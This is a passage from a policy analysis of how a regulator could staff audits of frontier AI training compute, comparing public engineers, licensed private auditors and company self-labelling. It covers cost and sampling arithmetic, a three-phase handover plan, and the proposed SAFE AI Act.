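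| Competence | Varies by firm, and may rest on one engineer | Good on law and security, but training engineers are hard to hire | Best knowledge of the company's own systems |
| Access | Whatever the law or contract allows | Potentially the widest, with legal powers and security clearance | Immediate, but the company can narrow it |
| Speed | Fast once a licensing scheme exists | Slow to recruit | Fastest to start |
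| Cost to the regulator | Daily fees, plus supervision | Salaries and training, even in quiet months | Little for the work itself, but the most supervision |
| Accountability | The firm can lose its licence or face a claim | The regulator answers to courts and legislators | Divided between the company and the regulator that relied on it |

An outside auditor's independence depends heavily on who appoints them. Stein and colleagues expect auditors who want to be reappointed to be careful if a public body chooses them and lenient if the company does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some AI evaluators admit they watch what they say so that companies will invite them back. She was talking about AI audits in general, not compute audits.

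Public employees can lose their independence too if they work at the company every day. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and almost become friends with the employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A compute inspector who comes for 15 days and then moves on to another company has less time to form such friendships.

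Outside engineers may cost more than the $2,000 a day assumed earlier for each member of an audit team. An engineer on METR's top advertised salary who spent 180 days a year on visits would cost about $3,200 per visit day, before overheads. A more realistic fee for engineers who work on AI training is $4,000 a day.

### Three ways to cover 210 missing days

The hypothetical programme for 20 sites needs 750 days of training engineers' time a year for its 50 visits. Suppose the regulator has hired three engineers, who supply 540 days. It is still short by 210 days, the work of 1.2 engineers. If recruiting and training more engineers takes 18 months, the regulator has to cover the gap some other way in the meantime.

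It could spend less time on clear cases. If 30 of the visits concern declarations far from any threshold, spending eight engineer-days on each instead of 15 saves 210 days. This costs nothing and involves nobody with a tie to the company. But a declaration may look clear only because the company left something out, and an engineer is less likely to notice that on a shorter visit. The three engineers would also have no time left for back-checks or urgent visits.

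Licensed auditors could take over some visits completely. Handing over fourteen visits would cover the 210 days, but the regulator has to check the auditors' work. If its engineers repeat about a fifth of the outside visits and spend three days reviewing each of the others, they have time for only 27 visits of their own. The auditors must then do the remaining 23, which takes 345 engineer-days and costs about $1.4 million. The auditors may also have ties to the companies, or be the same few engineers the regulator tried to hire.

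A third possibility is for the company's engineers to label every job in the scheduler's records and sign for the labels. The regulator's engineer would then check a random sample of 59 entries instead of 299. At ten minutes an entry, this saves 40 hours, or five working days, per visit and 210 days over 42 visits. The check would be weaker, though. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them falls from 95% to 45%. A company engineer who wanted to hide a job would also know which labels an outsider was least likely to question.

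The regulator can do better by combining the first two arrangements. Its own engineers would handle the 20 close cases and all the checking, while licensed auditors would supply the engineer for the 30 shorter visits. In the table, reviewing a report takes three days in a close case and one day in a clear one.

| Work | Public engineers' days | Licensed auditors' days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 close cases, at 15 days each | 300 | 0 |
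| 30 clear cases, at 8 days each | 0 | 240 |
| Repeating a fifth of each group | 108 | 0 |
| Reviewing the other 40 reports | 72 | 0 |
| Four urgent visits | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 540 | 240 |

At $4,000 a day, the outside engineers would cost $960,000 a year. Company engineers would still explain their records, but the regulator would not reduce its samples in return.

The plan is fragile because it depends on three people. If one of them left, the other two would supply 360 days, enough for every close case but only a third of the checking. The regulator should then give fewer clear visits to outside auditors, since it could no longer supervise them properly.

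### Decisions to keep with public staff

Some decisions should stay with the regulator even if outsiders do most of the auditing. The regulator should choose the sites, the auditor for each visit, and the log entries and checkpoints to sample, because a company that influenced those choices could steer inspectors away from a problem. It should also decide how the law treats disputed operations, such as repeated calculations or failed experiments. If each audit firm made its own rule, two identical training runs could fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Only the regulator should suspend an auditor, begin enforcement, or decide whether a refusal of access was justified.

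Written rules can make some of these decisions easier to defend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that, under an AI treaty, unusual compute activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected country has a powerful ally, because no other state wants to accuse it. A national regulator might be just as reluctant to accuse a large AI company, so it could adopt a similar rule. For example, it could always visit a site when there is an unexplained gap of more than 5% between the electricity the site uses and the electricity its declared jobs should need.

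### A transition in three phases

Evidence from other industries gives some support for starting with government inspectors. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, healthcare and several kinds of cybersecurity learned from continued access to companies' information and used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. Private auditors may learn just as much but keep it to themselves, as financial auditors did in the Enron scandal. The evidence does not show that audits were as good after private auditors took over.

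There is also a practical reason for this order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for listing obligations that depend on one another without saying which must come first. Third-party audits, for instance, rely on methods that do not exist yet. That criticism concerns safety audits. Methods for checking compute are easier to specify, but someone still has to try them on real training runs before the regulator can examine applicants on them.

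In the first phase, which might last 18 months, public engineers would do all the work that needs a training engineer. Each year, the 20 close cases and the checks on them would take 408 of their 540 days. They could spend another 80 days on ten of the clear cases and the remaining 52 writing the inspection procedure and building test cases with planted errors. Technicians would visit the other 20 clear cases without an engineer, and the regulator should disclose this in its public summaries.

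In the second phase, provisional auditors would supply the engineers for all 30 clear visits, under supervision. The regulator should repeat far more of these visits than it plans to in the long run, because a few good results are weak evidence that the auditors are reliable. If 10% of the auditors' reports were seriously wrong, six back-checks would find no serious errors about half the time. The regulator needs 29 back-checks without a serious error before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. At six a year, that would take nearly five years. Repeating half of the clear visits would produce 30 results in two years, but it would bring the public engineers' work to 543 days a year and leave no time for urgent visits. The regulator would need a fourth engineer by the start of the second phase, and should begin recruiting during the first phase.

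The regulator should also define a serious error in advance, such as a stated range that excludes the total found by the back-check. One such error in the first 29 results need not end the experiment, but the regulator would then need 46 results in total, with no further errors, to have the same confidence. These figures describe the auditors as a group. With four firms, each would have only seven or eight results, so the regulator should use test cases to judge them individually.

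If the results are good enough, the third phase would open full licences to more firms and reduce back-checks of clear cases to a fifth. Licensed auditors could also make the first estimate in close cases, as long as a public engineer made a second estimate without seeing theirs. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality. Compute auditors could share difficult cases through the regulator after removing the company's secrets. If the results are poor, the regulator should keep the scheme in its second phase or end it. Provisional licences should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes the back-check results and renews the licences.

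### The Jacobs and Beyer proposal

Representative Sara Jacobs told the journalist Irwin that a planned federal bill would have a similar transition, in which the government would do some of the auditing while IVOs built up their capacity.

On 19 November, Jacobs, fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of what appears to be the same bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stronger rules. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement does not specify who those outsiders would be or when they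 would take over from the government, or mention checks of training compute. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

In the transition Jacobs described to Irwin, government auditors make up for a shortage of private ones. In a compute programme, they would also learn what genuine training records look like so that they could test and supervise everyone else. The handover to private firms would depend on the results of back-checks, whereas a plan based on capacity could hand over the work as soon as there were enough firms, even if their work was poor. Even after a successful transition, public engineers would still make the final judgement in close cases.

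### The argument that government is too slow

The EU's AI Office took more than a year and a half after applications closed to announce a lead scientific adviser. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, could require outside tests of exported chips without first licensing any laboratories. Critics of government inspection can reasonably ask why a compute regulator should wait to hire its own staff when private firms could start inspecting sooner.

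The labour market strengthens their case. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Hatheway wants stronger independent oversight, but these figures suggest that a government team would struggle to recruit.

A small team could also become a bottleneck. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the newsletter amuse, imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban on building. Three public engineers would be an even narrower bottleneck than three firms. On the question of who should assess AI models, the article contrasts the FRONTIER Act's licensed private assessors with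 Representative Josh Gottheimer's plan for mandatory government review, and warns that even the private market could have too few assessors.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* replies that people who doubt the government's ability "have lost faith that we can do hard things", and notes that the Pentagon already stations its own staff inside contractors' factories. The Pentagon's practice is evidence that a government can run a large inspection service, but not that a regulator could hire three training engineers within a year.

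Licensing private auditors first would also be slow. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the Illinois law requires an audit and describes a profession that does not exist. Those audits will cover safety, but firms auditing compute would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the regulator. The regulator would also need its own AI training engineers to examine these firms, because without them it could not write good test cases or tell whether an applicant's utilisation estimate was sensible.

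Delay also does less harm in a compute audit than in the bridge example. The legal duties can apply while the company waits for an inspector, so it does not have to postpone releasing its model. The main harm from a slow start is that some false declarations go unchecked for longer.

The objection is strongest if the regulator cannot hire even three engineers. In that case, it should run the first two phases together. Two engineers borrowed from a national supercomputing centre could write the test cases and handle the most borderline declarations while provisional auditors start on the clear ones. The regulator would have less evidence about those auditors at the start, so it should treat their findings as provisional until a public engineer has reviewed them.

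### Facts that would change the allocation

The number of models matters most. If 200 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, as Epoch AI has projected, spending three days reviewing one report on each would take 600 days of work, which exceeds what three public engineers can do in a year. The regulator would need more engineers of its own, a higher threshold, or enough confidence in licensed auditors to review only a sample of their reports.

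Better equipment could also move work to private auditors. If chips had secure meters that recorded operations accurately, auditors could read utilisation directly instead of estimating it, and technicians could handle many of the close cases. Engineers would still have to decide which operations belonged to the model.

Rapid changes in training methods would have the opposite effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspection rules written in 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. An audit that changes that often may never become standardised enough to hand over. The regulator would then have to keep more of the work in-house or retest its licensed auditors every year.

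Political interference would be a reason to give outsiders more power. If ministers repeatedly cancelled visits to favoured companies, a legislature could let licensed auditors publish their own estimates or move the final decision to a body that ministers do not control.
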